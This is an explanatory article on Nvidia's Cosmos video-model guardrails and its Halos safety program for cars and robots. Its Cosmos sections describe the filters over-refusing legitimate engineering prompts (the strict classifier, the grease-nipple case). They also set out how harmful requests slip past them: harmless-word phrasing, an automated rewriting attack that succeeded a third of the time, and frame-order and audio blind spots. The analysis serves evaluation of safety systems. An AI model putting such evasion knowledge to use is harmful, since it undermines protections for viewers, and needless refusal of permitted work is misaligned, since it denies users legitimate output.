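# Nvidia's safety measures for physical AI: the Cosmos guardrails and the Halos program

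## What Cosmos and Halos are, and two meanings of safety

Nvidia, the American company whose processors run most large AI models, also sells computers and software for self-driving cars and robots. It calls these machines physical AI, meaning AI that perceives the physical world through sensors and acts on it through wheels, brakes or arms. Cosmos is a family of AI models that generate and interpret video of the physical world. Developers use it mainly to train and test the software of cars and robots. Halos is a safety program for cars and robots that run on Nvidia's chips. It includes hardware, an operating system, testing methods and an inspection lab.

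### Cosmos

Nvidia released the first Cosmos models in January 2025. The accompanying paper, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), introduced the term world foundation model for a large model, trained on video, that predicts or generates how a physical scene develops. The model takes the frames observed so far, x₀ to xₜ, and a perturbation, cₜ, and predicts the next frame, xₜ₊₁. The perturbation may be a robot's movement, a random disturbance or a change described in words. Repeating this step produces a video of how the scene might develop.

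The researchers wanted a world model because data for training robots is scarce. The data has to pair what a robot observed with what it did, and an untrained robot that gathers it by experiment can damage itself or its surroundings. Failures in a generated world do no real damage. A developer can use Cosmos to test a policy (the program that chooses a machine's actions) before running it on hardware, to train the policy, to plan by comparing possible futures, or to make synthetic training footage. The researchers said that they had no experimental results yet for these uses, and that a plan can be no better than the world model behind it.

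Nvidia first released Cosmos as separate lines of models. Predict generates future video, Transfer turns inputs such as depth maps into realistic footage, and Reason answers questions about what happens in a video. Nvidia merged them in Cosmos 3, launched on June 1, 2026. Because Cosmos 3 can output movements as well as pictures, Nvidia (2026) also offered it as a starting point for robot policies in the launch announcement. According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), Cosmos 3 was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the small units into which such models break their input. The training data included nearly a billion images, 400 million real and synthetic videos, and recordings of human and robot actions.

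Cosmos 3 is the current generation, though Nvidia's naming is inconsistent. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a reference page last updated in August 2026, lists it in sizes of 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. The smallest, Cosmos 3 Edge, launched in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (2026). In October, Briski (2026) referred to "Cosmos 3.5 world models" in a post on Nvidia's blog, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. Two weeks later, Joshi (2026) used the name "Cosmos 3" in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*.

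That November release consists of four 16-billion-parameter models for simulating scenes that respond to a machine's actions. The developer Andrew O'Shei compared two of them on his blog. In one, a conventional physics simulator calculates contacts and distances, and the neural network only renders the camera image. In the other, the network predicts the images directly from a robot's control signals. In *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, O'Shei (2026) considers the first far more reliable for checking a robot's policy, because small physical errors in the second compound from frame to frame. He adds that the real test is whether policies trained in these worlds work on actual hardware. This sensible reservation applies to every use of Cosmos as a testing ground.

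Nvidia lists the robot makers 1X, Agility and Figure AI among the companies that have adopted Cosmos, along with General Motors, Uber and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Briski adds Porsche and Siemens as users of a new set of Cosmos tools for preparing training data. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced GR00T 2, a model for controlling robots that is based on Cosmos.

### Halos

Nvidia announced Halos in March 2025 as a safety system for autonomous vehicles. The company grouped its car computers, DriveOS operating system, simulation tools, safety research and a newly accredited inspection lab under one name, though much of this already existed. Carmakers can adopt all of Halos or only parts of it.

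Nvidia launched Halos for robots, which grew out of its much older program for cars, on June 22, 2026. The robot version runs a software stack called Halos OS on IGX Thor, an industrial computer with safety circuits on the chip. Nvidia (2026) reported at the launch that the first user is Agility, which is building parts of Halos into the system that detects people around its humanoid robot Digit. Digit works in warehouses and factories for customers such as Amazon and Toyota's Canadian plants. At launch, the core robot software was in early access for registered developers.

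Nvidia has expanded Halos through additions rather than numbered versions. The latest large addition, presented in Berlin on October 21, 2026, is Halos SAFE, a framework for collecting safety evidence from simulation, hardware tests, road tests and cars in service. Volvo Cars plans to combine Halos OS with its own safety systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). The Swedish freight company Einride is pairing Halos with Cosmos for its driverless trucks. Potter notes in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects shown in Berlin was yet a full commercial service on public roads.

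Nvidia (2026) divides the work of Halos for cars among three computers: one trains the driving model, one simulates traffic with the help of Cosmos, and one is in the car. Some of the evidence that a car is safe may therefore come from scenes that Cosmos generated.

### One word for two aims

Nvidia uses the word "guardrail" for both products, but with largely different aims. In the Cosmos paper, the guardrail is a two-stage filter, with a pre-Guard that blocks harmful prompts and a post-Guard that blocks harmful video. When it launched Halos, Nvidia described "design-time, deployment-time and validation-time guardrails", meaning measures to keep a car from crashing.

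For the Cosmos kind of safety, a typical hazard is a user who asks for sexual footage. Nvidia gives the example "Video of a naked person" in *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, its page for one of the Cosmos models, where it describes how its testers probe the filters. If the filters miss the request, the model produces the video, and the harm falls on the people who watch it or on someone whose likeness appears in it.

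The kind of safety Halos addresses matters when, for example, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, a situation described in Nvidia's *How Cosmos 3 Helps Physical AI Think Before It Acts*. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters every second. If the software fails to detect the pedestrian, or detects them but the computer has frozen, the car hits them, and filtering afterwards won't help.

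A content filter can refuse any doubtful request, and the worst result is an annoyed user with no video. A car on a highway cannot simply stop when a situation is unclear, because stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous.

The Cosmos filters also don't address physical safety. Nvidia says that by default they consist of a list of forbidden words, a text classifier, a video classifier and a tool that blurs faces. None of these checks whether the physics is right or examines the robot movements that Cosmos 3 can generate. A clip of a pedestrian gliding unharmed through the hood of a car would presumably pass because it contains no nudity or gore, but it could do more damage than an offensive one if used to train a self-driving car.

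"Content guardrail" is a clearer name for the Cosmos filters. Engineers had a vocabulary for physical safety decades before Nvidia started using the word "safety", and almost everything in Halos depends on that vocabulary.

### Functional safety from the beginning

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the closing jaws of a metal press. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A safety function brings a machine to a safe state or keeps it there. For example, a press may have a row of light beams in front of its jaws and a circuit that stops the press when a hand breaks a beam. The worker's safety then depends on that circuit. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in electrical and electronic systems, and achieving it involves making such circuits dependable.

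Engineers sort these faults by origin. A random fault occurs in a single unit when, for example, a wire breaks, a transistor wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Its timing in any one chip is unpredictable, but the rate across many chips is steady enough to measure. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, such as confusing miles with kilometers. Every copy of the product has the fault, and it appears whenever the right conditions occur.

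The classic remedy for random faults is redundancy, or having more than one component able to do the job, so that the second can take over or at least reveal that the first has failed. Redundancy does not help with a systematic fault if the second component is a copy of the first, because both will make the same mistake at the same time. Engineers address systematic faults with diversity (two channels of different design) and, above all, a disciplined development process with reviews, tests and records at every step.

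According to Nvidia's safety report on autonomous vehicles, the German testing company TÜV SÜD found that Nvidia's Orin car chip meets the strictest of four automotive safety levels for systematic faults, but only the second-lowest for its handling of random faults. A carmaker that needs the strictest level for both has to compensate elsewhere in the design, for instance with a second chip.

The safe state depends on the machine. The press can simply stop. A car with driver assistance can hand control back to the driver, who supervises it at all times. Nvidia explains in the same report that a self-driving car, which has nobody to hand over to, must keep operating after a failure until it reaches what engineers call a minimal-risk condition, such as being stopped at the roadside. This is much harder to achieve because part of the system has to keep working while another part is broken.

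### How strict is strict enough: ASIL and SIL

The automotive industry grades safety functions by how much effort they require, using automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The grade comes from three estimates about a hazard: the severity of the likely injuries (S1 to S3), the exposure, or how often cars are in a situation where the failure would matter (E1 to E4), and the controllability, or how well the people involved could still avoid the harm (C1 to C3, with C3 the hardest to control).

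Suppose a car's electronic brakes do not respond when the driver presses the pedal. At highway speed, behind slowing traffic, people may well die, so the severity is S3. Drivers often travel at speed behind other vehicles, so the exposure is E4. Most drivers could not avoid a crash without brakes, so the controllability is C3. The official table matches the sum of these three numbers. Here the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality control.

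The rating changes with the circumstances. If a mechanical backup lets more than nine in ten drivers stop by pressing the pedal harder, controllability improves to C2, the total falls to 9, and the hazard is rated ASIL C. If the original failure, without the backup, happens at walking pace in a parking lot, it could cause bruises but not deaths (S1), almost every trip includes some parking (E4), and a driver can usually reach for the parking brake (C2). The total is 7, or ASIL A. The brakes must meet the strictest rating among these situations, so a car without the backup needs brakes developed to ASIL D.

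Exposure refers to how likely the driving situation is, not how likely the brakes are to fail. The engineers assume the failure and assess what would follow. The ASIL then determines how hard they must work to prevent it. In a robotaxi, controllability does little to lower the ASIL, because nobody sits at the pedals and most dangerous failures are rated C3.

Outside the car industry the usual grade is the safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For safety functions that are in constant or frequent use, each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures per hour:

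| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | at least 10⁻⁸ and below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years, but a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year runs 50 million hours annually. At SIL 3, that fleet could expect between one dangerous failure every two years and five a year. At SIL 2, it could expect five to fifty a year. A dangerous failure here means that the safety function is unavailable when needed, which leads to an injury only if someone is also in harm's way.

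These rates describe random hardware faults. No one can compute an hourly rate for a design mistake that nobody has noticed, so for systematic faults a SIL sets requirements for the development process. SILs also apply to complete safety functions, though product descriptions can make this unclear. Nvidia describes a separate safety processor inside IGX Thor as "SIL 3 capable", which means that engineers can use it as part of a SIL 3 function, but a robot does not have such a function just because it contains the chip.

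### The standards

The SIL scale comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions made of electrical, electronic and programmable parts in any industry. ISO 26262 adapts that standard to road vehicles and defines the ASIL scale. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of a machine's controls, such as the switch that stops a saw when someone opens its cover, and uses its own scale of performance levels from a to e. Robot makers work mostly with IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, and carmakers with ISO 26262.

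All three deal with things that break or that someone designed wrongly. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian even when every component is working, because its cameras and software are not good enough to pick out a person in a dark coat at night. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers this kind of risk under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Nvidia gives the pedestrian example itself and writes that perception failures must be "sufficiently rare". The difficulty of deciding how rare is sufficient, and of showing that a car meets that standard, is a large part of why self-driving cars are hard to approve.

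Standards for AI itself are recent. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and the monitoring of a model in use. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI in functional safety across industries. It is a technical report, so it gives descriptions and advice but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. Nvidia, whose staff help to write the new document, still called it "upcoming" in June 2026. A company that advertises alignment with TR 5469 has followed good advice, but the report contains few criteria that a product could fail to meet.

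UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, instead mainly requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer of a driverless shuttle might claim that it is safe on one campus, in daylight, below 25 km/h. Those limits are its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The developer then has to break the claim into smaller ones (the shuttle detects cyclists, it notices when fog sets in) and support each with tests or analyses. UL 4600 lists what the argument has to address but doesn't prescribe a technology or a passing score, so developers can use machine learning, but much depends on the assessor's judgment.

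### Why a learned model fits badly

The older standards evolved around software that people specify and then write. Nvidia follows the traditional sequence, the V-model, in its car development. Engineers start from a hazard, derive a safety goal, break it down into hardware and software requirements, and write the code. They then test from the bottom up, checking each unit against its own requirement, then the assembled parts, then the whole system. If a test fails, they can trace the failure to a line of code or a sentence in a specification and correct it.

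Engineers can trace very little in a neural network. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which is why engineers train a network instead. The training examples take the place of the specification, but they don't cover the cases they leave out. Training produces a large set of numbers, and no particular number handles the recognition of people in wheelchairs. Reviewing the code helps little, because the code is a short program of multiplications that would look the same in a good network and a bad one. Checking whether the tests have run every line, a standard measure of thoroughness, is nearly useless because a single picture runs almost all of them. An engineer who retrains the network to fix one mistake may cause others in situations that it used to handle well.

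Older self-driving software divided its networks into separate modules. One detected objects, another predicted their movements, another planned a path, and engineers could test what passed between them. An end-to-end driving model has no such divisions and turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Marco Pavone, who leads Nvidia's research on autonomous vehicles, said at the Halos launch that such systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers can't design and check the parts one by one and then rely on the combined system. Pavone offered this as a reason for Halos, but it is also a difficulty that Halos itself faces.

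Redundancy is also less effective for neural networks. Two copies of a network will miss the same pedestrian, and even two different networks may fail in the same situations if their developers trained them on similar footage.

The usual solution is to keep the learned model out of the safety function. The network drives, while a simpler system that engineers can specify and test by traditional methods monitors it and intervenes when necessary. This works well when the trigger is simple, like a hand in a light beam or a motor turning too fast. But for a car in a street or a humanoid in a warehouse aisle, the trigger is a person who could be standing, crouching or half hidden behind a pallet. Simple sensors can detect an obstacle, which may be enough for a slow machine with room to stop. To recognize a person in time and predict where they are heading, the monitoring system needs its own learned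 model, and its developers then face the same questions about that model. TR 5469 reflects this difficulty by sorting AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can handle with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional measures, and technology for which nobody yet knows adequate measures.

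## How Cosmos checks the user's prompt

A developer usually starts a Cosmos video by describing the scene in writing. Pre-Guard checks this text before the model generates anything. In the version that Nvidia released in January 2025, the prompt first has to pass a blocklist of forbidden words and then Aegis, a language model that Nvidia trained to recognize harmful requests. A prompt that fails either check produces no video. If it passes both, another language model, the prompt upsampler, rewrites it in much greater detail, and pre-Guard checks the new text as well. Cosmos 3 still uses a blocklist but replaces Aegis with a different classifier.

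### The blocklist

Pre-Guard compares the words in the prompt with a list that Nvidia describes, in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, as "a large corpus of explicit and objectionable words". It first lemmatizes the prompt, so that the list doesn't have to include every form of a word. A tool called WordNetLemmatizer uses a database of English to reduce each word to its dictionary form, turning "knives" into "knife", for example. A single match is enough to reject the whole prompt.

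The blocklist code that Nvidia (2025) released also checks the prompt's original wording, not just the lemmatized version, and tolerates small differences in spelling. Some entries match only whole words, so "assembly" isn't blocked for containing "ass". Words on an exempt list pass even if they resemble a forbidden one.

A word list is fast and gives the same answer every time, and an engineer who receives a complaint can find the word responsible and remove it from the list. But it matches words without considering the rest of the sentence, so it blocks some harmless prompts and allows some harmful ones.

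### A grease nipple and a pair of socks

An engineer who needs footage for training a maintenance robot might write, "A robot arm presses a grease gun onto the nipples of a conveyor bearing." A grease nipple is the small metal fitting through which grease enters a bearing. The lemmatizer turns "nipples" into "nipple". If that word is on the blocklist, as it may well be on a list of sexually explicit terms, pre-Guard rejects this ordinary maintenance request. Nvidia could exempt the word, but then it would also pass in a request for sexual footage.

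A blocklist can also make the opposite mistake and pass a harmful prompt made of harmless words. In an example from Nvidia's description of the guardrail, "A dog is playing with a ball" passes and "A man wearing only socks" does not. Nobody would put "man", "wearing", "only" or "socks" on a blocklist. To catch this prompt, a filter has to interpret the whole sentence, which is the purpose of Aegis.

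Aegis can't unblock the prompt about the grease nipple, however, because a match on the blocklist ends the process before Aegis receives the prompt. It can only help indirectly, by allowing Nvidia to leave ambiguous words off the list and have Aegis judge them in context. Nvidia doesn't seem to have done this much, since it writes in the Cosmos paper that it uses a "comprehensive" set of keywords to protect users as much as possible.

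### How Nvidia made Aegis

Aegis is based on Llama Guard, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters that classifies text. Llama Guard takes a written safety policy followed by the text to judge, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" with the category of any violation. Because the policy is ordinary text, other developers can replace it with their own and then train the model further on examples labeled under the new policy.

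In *AEGIS*, four Nvidia researchers (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) started with prompts from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots less harmful. They used a Mistral model to write replies, and twelve annotators labeled the resulting conversations. The labeled dataset had 26,541 examples when they wrote the paper, each with at least three annotations. Although the annotators were trained and worked from the same guidelines, they agreed with one another about what was harmful only about 74% of the time.

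The researchers trained the classifiers on 11,000 of these examples using low-rank adaptation. This method leaves each large table of numbers (W) in the original model unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two smaller tables, B and A. B has only 16 columns and A has only 16 rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W, which let the training fit on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

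In the paper, the name Aegis also refers to a larger system that combines several classifiers. Each classifier's weight starts at 1 and shrinks after every mistake, so the system comes to rely on whichever one does best on the texts it receives. Cosmos uses only one of these classifiers, without the larger system that adjusts the weights.

### The defensive version

The annotators labeled texts "Needs Caution" when they couldn't call them safe or unsafe without more context. Ghosh and colleagues trained a permissive version of Llama Guard, which counts these texts as safe, and a defensive version, which counts them as unsafe. Nvidia chose the defensive version for Cosmos because it limits more strictly what users may request.

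The paper contains scores for both. Most are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect filter scores 1. The last column of the table gives the percentage of the 100 clearly unsafe prompts in SimpleSafetyTests that each model caught.

| Classifier | Nvidia's test set (F1) | OpenAI's moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) | SimpleSafetyTests |
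|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 87% |
| Aegis, permissive | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 98% |
| Aegis, defensive | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 100% |

The defensive version looks best on Nvidia's own test set and on SimpleSafetyTests, but these are the least demanding comparisons. SimpleSafetyTests contains no harmless prompts, so a filter that rejected everything would also score 100%. Nvidia's test set has 639 unsafe texts, 412 safe ones and 148 that need caution. Rejecting all of them would give an F1 score of 0.70, or 0.79 if the texts that need caution count as unsafe, so the defensive version's 0.85 is less impressive than it appears.

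The defensive version does worse than the permissive one on the two outside datasets, and on OpenAI's it also does worse than the Llama Guard model it is based on. Ghosh and colleagues note that OpenAI's dataset contains many borderline cases, and a strict filter presumably flags too many of them. The defensive version is stricter than the permissive one, but the two are almost equally good at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. Both score 0.941 on Nvidia's test set on a measure that covers every possible threshold.

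The researchers also tested the classifiers against an automated attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites harmful requests. The attack succeeded in two thirds of attempts against the original Llama Guard and in one third against the fine-tuned model. In most of these cases, the classifier produced garbled output instead of a usable verdict. One third is still a high rate, though the sample was small.

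None of these tests involved video. Aegis learned from conversations in which people ask a chatbot for advice or insult it, whereas a Cosmos prompt describes what a camera would see. The scores in the Aegis paper therefore don't show how well the classifier handles Cosmos prompts. Nvidia's red team later tested the filters on prompts written for Cosmos.

Strict filtering also causes more problems for Cosmos than for a chatbot, because developers of self-driving cars want synthetic footage of rare and dangerous events. One sample prompt in the Cosmos paper describes a multi-car pile-up on a foggy highway. The Aegis guidelines include damage to property in their definition of violence, but they make an exception for neutral depictions in context, so this prompt should pass. If the developer adds an injured driver lying on the asphalt, the request comes close to the "vivid violent imagery" that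 the policy forbids, and the defensive version tends to reject such borderline requests. Ghosh and colleagues themselves call over-defensiveness "a big problem in safety systems". A strict default makes much more sense for a public demonstration page than for an engineer training a car to recognize casualties.

### Eleven categories out of thirteen

The Aegis policy has 13 categories, but Nvidia lists only 11 as grounds for rejecting a Cosmos prompt: violence, sexual content, criminal planning, weapons, substance abuse, suicide, child sexual abuse material, hatred, harassment, threats and profanity. On its page for the Cosmos 3 reasoning model, Nvidia states that there are 13 categories but names the same 11. The two it leaves out are personal information and Needs Caution, which are both in the policy in the Aegis paper.

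There is a practical case for not checking prompts for personal information. The policy forbids names, addresses and phone numbers, and treats physical characteristics as potentially identifying. Applied strictly, it could block a prompt for a video of a delivery robot stopping at a particular street address. Cosmos handles privacy mainly by blurring faces in the generated video.

The omission of Needs Caution is harder to understand, because the defensive version differs from the permissive one in treating that category as unsafe. Nvidia states that any prompt outside the 11 categories counts as safe. Taken literally, this rule would undo some of the strictness for which Nvidia chose the defensive version. The Cosmos paper does not explain this apparent inconsistency.

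### The prompt upsampler

Users tend to write short prompts that leave most of the scene unspecified. The upsampler fills in the missing details, which Nvidia says is meant to improve output quality. In Cosmos 3, it turns a short description into a structured prompt with labeled fields.

Nvidia also presents the upsampler as a safety measure. It says the model "indirectly" sanitizes the prompt by avoiding objectionable meanings and associations when it rewrites the text. A dubious prompt that got past the first two checks may therefore come out milder. Nvidia gives no figures for how often this happens, and relying on it seems unwise because the upsampler is mainly meant to add to the prompt.

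The details that the upsampler adds can be harmful even when the user's prompt is not. For example, a developer who wants to train a warehouse robot to stop when someone has had an accident might write, "A worker lies on the floor beside a forklift." The upsampler has to add details about the lighting, the worker's clothes and the worker's condition, and these may include a crushed leg and a pool of blood. From this longer description, the video model generates a gory scene that the developer didn't ask for. Nvidia calls this problem "Prompt Upsampler Toxicity" and treats it as a separate category in its safety tests.

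Checking the original prompt more carefully would not solve the problem, because the upsampler adds the harmful detail later. The example settings in Nvidia's *Cosmos* code repository include a temperature of 0.7, so the upsampler chooses its words partly at random. The same prompt could produce a harmless description with one random seed and a bloody one with another.

For this reason, pre-Guard checks the text before and after the upsampler rewrites it. Nvidia's *Cosmos Guardrail* documentation, written for the first generation of models, specifies that the blocklist and Aegis apply to "input prompts and upsampled prompts". Checking the original prompt is still useful because the rewrite might remove or soften the wording that revealed a harmful request. In Cosmos 3, Nvidia recommends the upsampler for short prompts, and developers can run it as a separate step. If they submit only the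 expanded text, the filter checks only that text.

The blocklist is also more likely to wrongly reject longer prompts. If, hypothetically, one harmless word in 10,000 triggered a false match, the list would wrongly reject about 0.1% of ten-word prompts but 3% of 300-word prompts. Nvidia advises users to keep prompts under 300 words. False matches are likely to be more common in technical descriptions full of tools and machine parts than in ordinary prose.

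Pre-Guard checks only text. Cosmos 3 also accepts images, video and recorded movements, so Nvidia has to rely on the filters for generated video to catch anything harmful in those inputs.

### Which classifier Cosmos uses now

Nvidia's pages list different prompt checks for Cosmos 3. The page for the reasoning model still names Aegis, while a reference page from August 2026 lists a blocklist and "a Qwen3Guard text classifier" as the default. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba developed Qwen3Guard.

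The reference page is almost certainly right. vLLM, an open-source program for running large models, also names Qwen3Guard in its code for connecting to the Cosmos 3 guardrail. The page that names Aegis appears to consist of old text. Its description of the guardrail matches the one on Nvidia's *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b* page, which is for an earlier model. It also lists a training set of about 100 million video clips, which is the figure for the first Cosmos models, not Cosmos 3.

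Nvidia has changed the classifier at least twice. In January 2025, *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* contained Aegis. For Predict 2, which Nvidia archived in October 2025, it used Llama Guard 3, a later model from Meta. Nvidia tells users in its setup guide to accept the Llama Guard 3 license terms before they download the weights, and identifies the model as the basis for content moderation in its project description. Nvidia then switched to Qwen3Guard for Cosmos 3. Developers who install Cosmos 3 still request access to "Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail", so the package name does not show which classifier is in use.

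Nvidia still makes its own classifiers. It released *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) after Aegis, and its *nemotron-3-content-safety* is a smaller model built on Google's Gemma 3. Nvidia may have chosen Qwen3Guard partly for its permissive Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't require users to accept Meta's terms. Language coverage may be another reason, since Qwen3Guard handles up to 119 languages, while the blocklist's lemmatizer works only in English.

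The new classifier also handles doubtful cases differently. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) argues that a plain choice between safe and unsafe doesn't work well because organizations tolerate different things. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "Controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, according to the *Qwen3Guard-Stream* documentation from the software company Mozilla.ai. This label closely resembles the old Needs Caution category.

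Cosmos, however, still has to either generate the video or refuse, so the text check in the vLLM code either passes the prompt or returns an error. Nvidia must have decided whether "Controversial" counts as safe, but the reference page doesn't include that decision. It may matter more than the change of model to a developer who needs footage of a pile-up with casualties.

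## How Cosmos checks the generated video and blurs faces

Post-Guard examines the finished video for harmful content that the prompt checks missed. One of its filters rejects unsafe videos, and the other pixelates faces.

### From a frame to a verdict

The video filter processes each frame as a separate picture. It uses SigLIP, a Google model trained to match pictures with their captions, to compute an embedding for each frame, which is a list of numbers that summarizes what the picture contains. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings even when their pixels differ a lot. For example, a street at noon and the same street at dusk have similar embeddings, and both are very different from the embedding of an operating room.

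A small neural network then uses this list to sort the frame into one of several classes. The network is a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds, in which each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple function. Some classes count as safe and others as unsafe, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*. If the network puts even one frame in an unsafe class, post-Guard rejects the whole video.

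SigLIP already distinguishes knives from spatulas, so Nvidia only had to train the small network, which needs far fewer labeled examples and adds little computing time. But the small network can only use what the embedding contains. Nvidia chose the SigLIP version "so400m-patch14-384", whose name indicates that it works on images of 384 by 384 pixels, while a Cosmos 3 frame at the highest resolution is 1,280 by 720. If the filter shrinks the whole frame to fit, a handgun 40 pixels wide becomes 12 pixels wide, and the embedding may contain no trace of it.

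### Where the labels came from

To build training data for the classifier, Nvidia sampled a large set of videos from its own collection, extracted frames and had a vision-language model (a model that can answer questions about pictures) classify each one. It also generated videos with Cosmos to cover unusual cases and categories with few examples. Human annotators then labeled some of the data, and Nvidia treats their labels as the "gold standard".

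Labels from a vision-language model save human labor, but the classifier also learns that model's mistakes. If the model regularly mislabels spilled hydraulic fluid as blood, the classifier will too, and only the human labels can expose the error. How much they help depends on their share of the data, which the Cosmos paper doesn't specify.

The generated videos supply scenes that are rare in ordinary footage. They also let the classifier learn from the kind of video it will later check, including the odd distortions that generated video tends to have. This second benefit fades as the video models change. The classifier originally learned from the output of the first Cosmos models, so unless Nvidia has retrained it since, it now checks footage from a much newer generator.

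Nvidia says it balanced the training data to limit both false alarms and misses, but it doesn't give a rate for either. On the guardrail package's page, Nvidia lists "Human Evaluation" as the performance metric, with no number, and warns that the guardrail can classify offensive content as safe.

### The cost of the one-frame rule

Without a published error rate, one can still work out how the rule behaves. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000, which would be a very good result for a single picture. A video gets through only if every one of its frames does. If p is the false-alarm rate per frame, n is the number of frames and the errors are independent, the share of harmless videos that the filter rejects is

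1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a clip of 121 frames, about five seconds at 24 frames per second, this comes to 1 − 0.999¹²¹, or roughly 11%. Cosmos 3 makes longer clips, with a default of 189 frames, or 7.9 seconds. The maximum is 300 frames according to Nvidia's code repository, but 400 according to its model page, *Cosmos 3* (2026).

But the errors are not really independent. Neighboring frames look almost the same, so their embeddings are too, and a classifier that misjudges one frame will probably misjudge the next. The last column of the table gives the results if errors come in blocks of 12 frames, or half a second, and each block counts as one independent trial.

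| Frames | Length at 24 frames per second | Harmless videos rejected, independent errors | Harmless videos rejected, half-second blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 5.0 seconds | 11% | 1.0% |
| 189 | 7.9 seconds | 17% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 12.5 seconds | 26% | 2.5% |

If the classifier always got a scene entirely right or entirely wrong, the rate would be 0.1% for any length. The figures based on half-second blocks are probably more accurate than those that assume independence, though the block length is a guess.

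A false alarm at this stage wastes more computing time than a rejected prompt because the model has already generated the video. Nvidia estimates that its largest Cosmos 3 model needs about three minutes per clip on two H200 processors. At that rate, for every 1,000 harmless clips of the default length, the filter would discard nearly nine hours of computing if errors were independent, or about 50 minutes with half-second blocks. As with the prompt filter, most false alarms would probably involve harmless scenes that resemble harmful ones, such as crash tests or first-aid exercises.

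In return, the one-frame rule gives the classifier many chances to catch something harmful. Suppose it recognizes only 60% of bloody frames. If ten frames show blood and the errors are independent, it misses all ten in about one case in 10,000. But neighboring frames are similar, which reduces this advantage too. If the classifier misses a wound from a particular angle, it will probably miss it for the whole shot, and the chance of missing the video is then closer to 40%.

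Nvidia could instead require several flagged frames in a row before blocking a video. That would remove almost all isolated false alarms and would rarely let harmful content through, since objects in a video seldom appear for only one frame. It would do little about errors that last for half a second, which require a better classifier.

### Harm that unfolds over time

The filter looks for any unsafe frame and ignores the order of frames, so shuffling or reversing them would not change the result. For example, a clip might show a forklift driving toward a worker and pinning them against a wall. Played in reverse, it shows the forklift backing away from a worker standing by a wall. The two clips contain identical frames, so the filter must pass both or reject both, even though only one shows an accident.

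Some videos are harmful even though no single frame is. A light that flashes several times a second can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, but each frame shows only a bright or dark room. Similarly, if a video shows someone following a stranger through several streets, any one frame shows only two people walking.

A classifier that received several frames together could catch some of these cases, but it would need more computation. Checking frames one at a time is understandable given the content Nvidia mainly wants to exclude, since nudity and gore are usually visible in a still picture. However, Cosmos 3 can also generate sound with the video, and the guardrail package accepts only text and video frames, so a shouted slur over harmless pictures would pass.

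### How the face filter works

Post-Guard's other filter changes the video instead of rejecting it. RetinaFace, a widely used face detector, searches the frames for faces and draws a box around each. If the detector is highly confident and the box is larger than 20 by 20 pixels, the filter pixelates the area inside. It replaces each small block of the picture with a single color, turning the face into a coarse mosaic. Nvidia calls this blurring. The filter leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, which matters to developers who need footage of people.

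How close a person must be for the filter to pixelate their face depends on the camera's field of view and the video's resolution. A face is about 16 centimeters wide. In a video 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, it reaches the filter's 20-pixel threshold at about 9 meters. At Cosmos 3's default resolution, 832 pixels wide, that distance drops to just under 6 meters. With a 120-degree field of view, it is 3 meters even at the higher resolution. Most pedestrians in a driving video are farther away than that, so the filter doesn't pixelate their faces. In a video for a household or warehouse robot, it will pixelate the faces of almost everyone the robot deals with.

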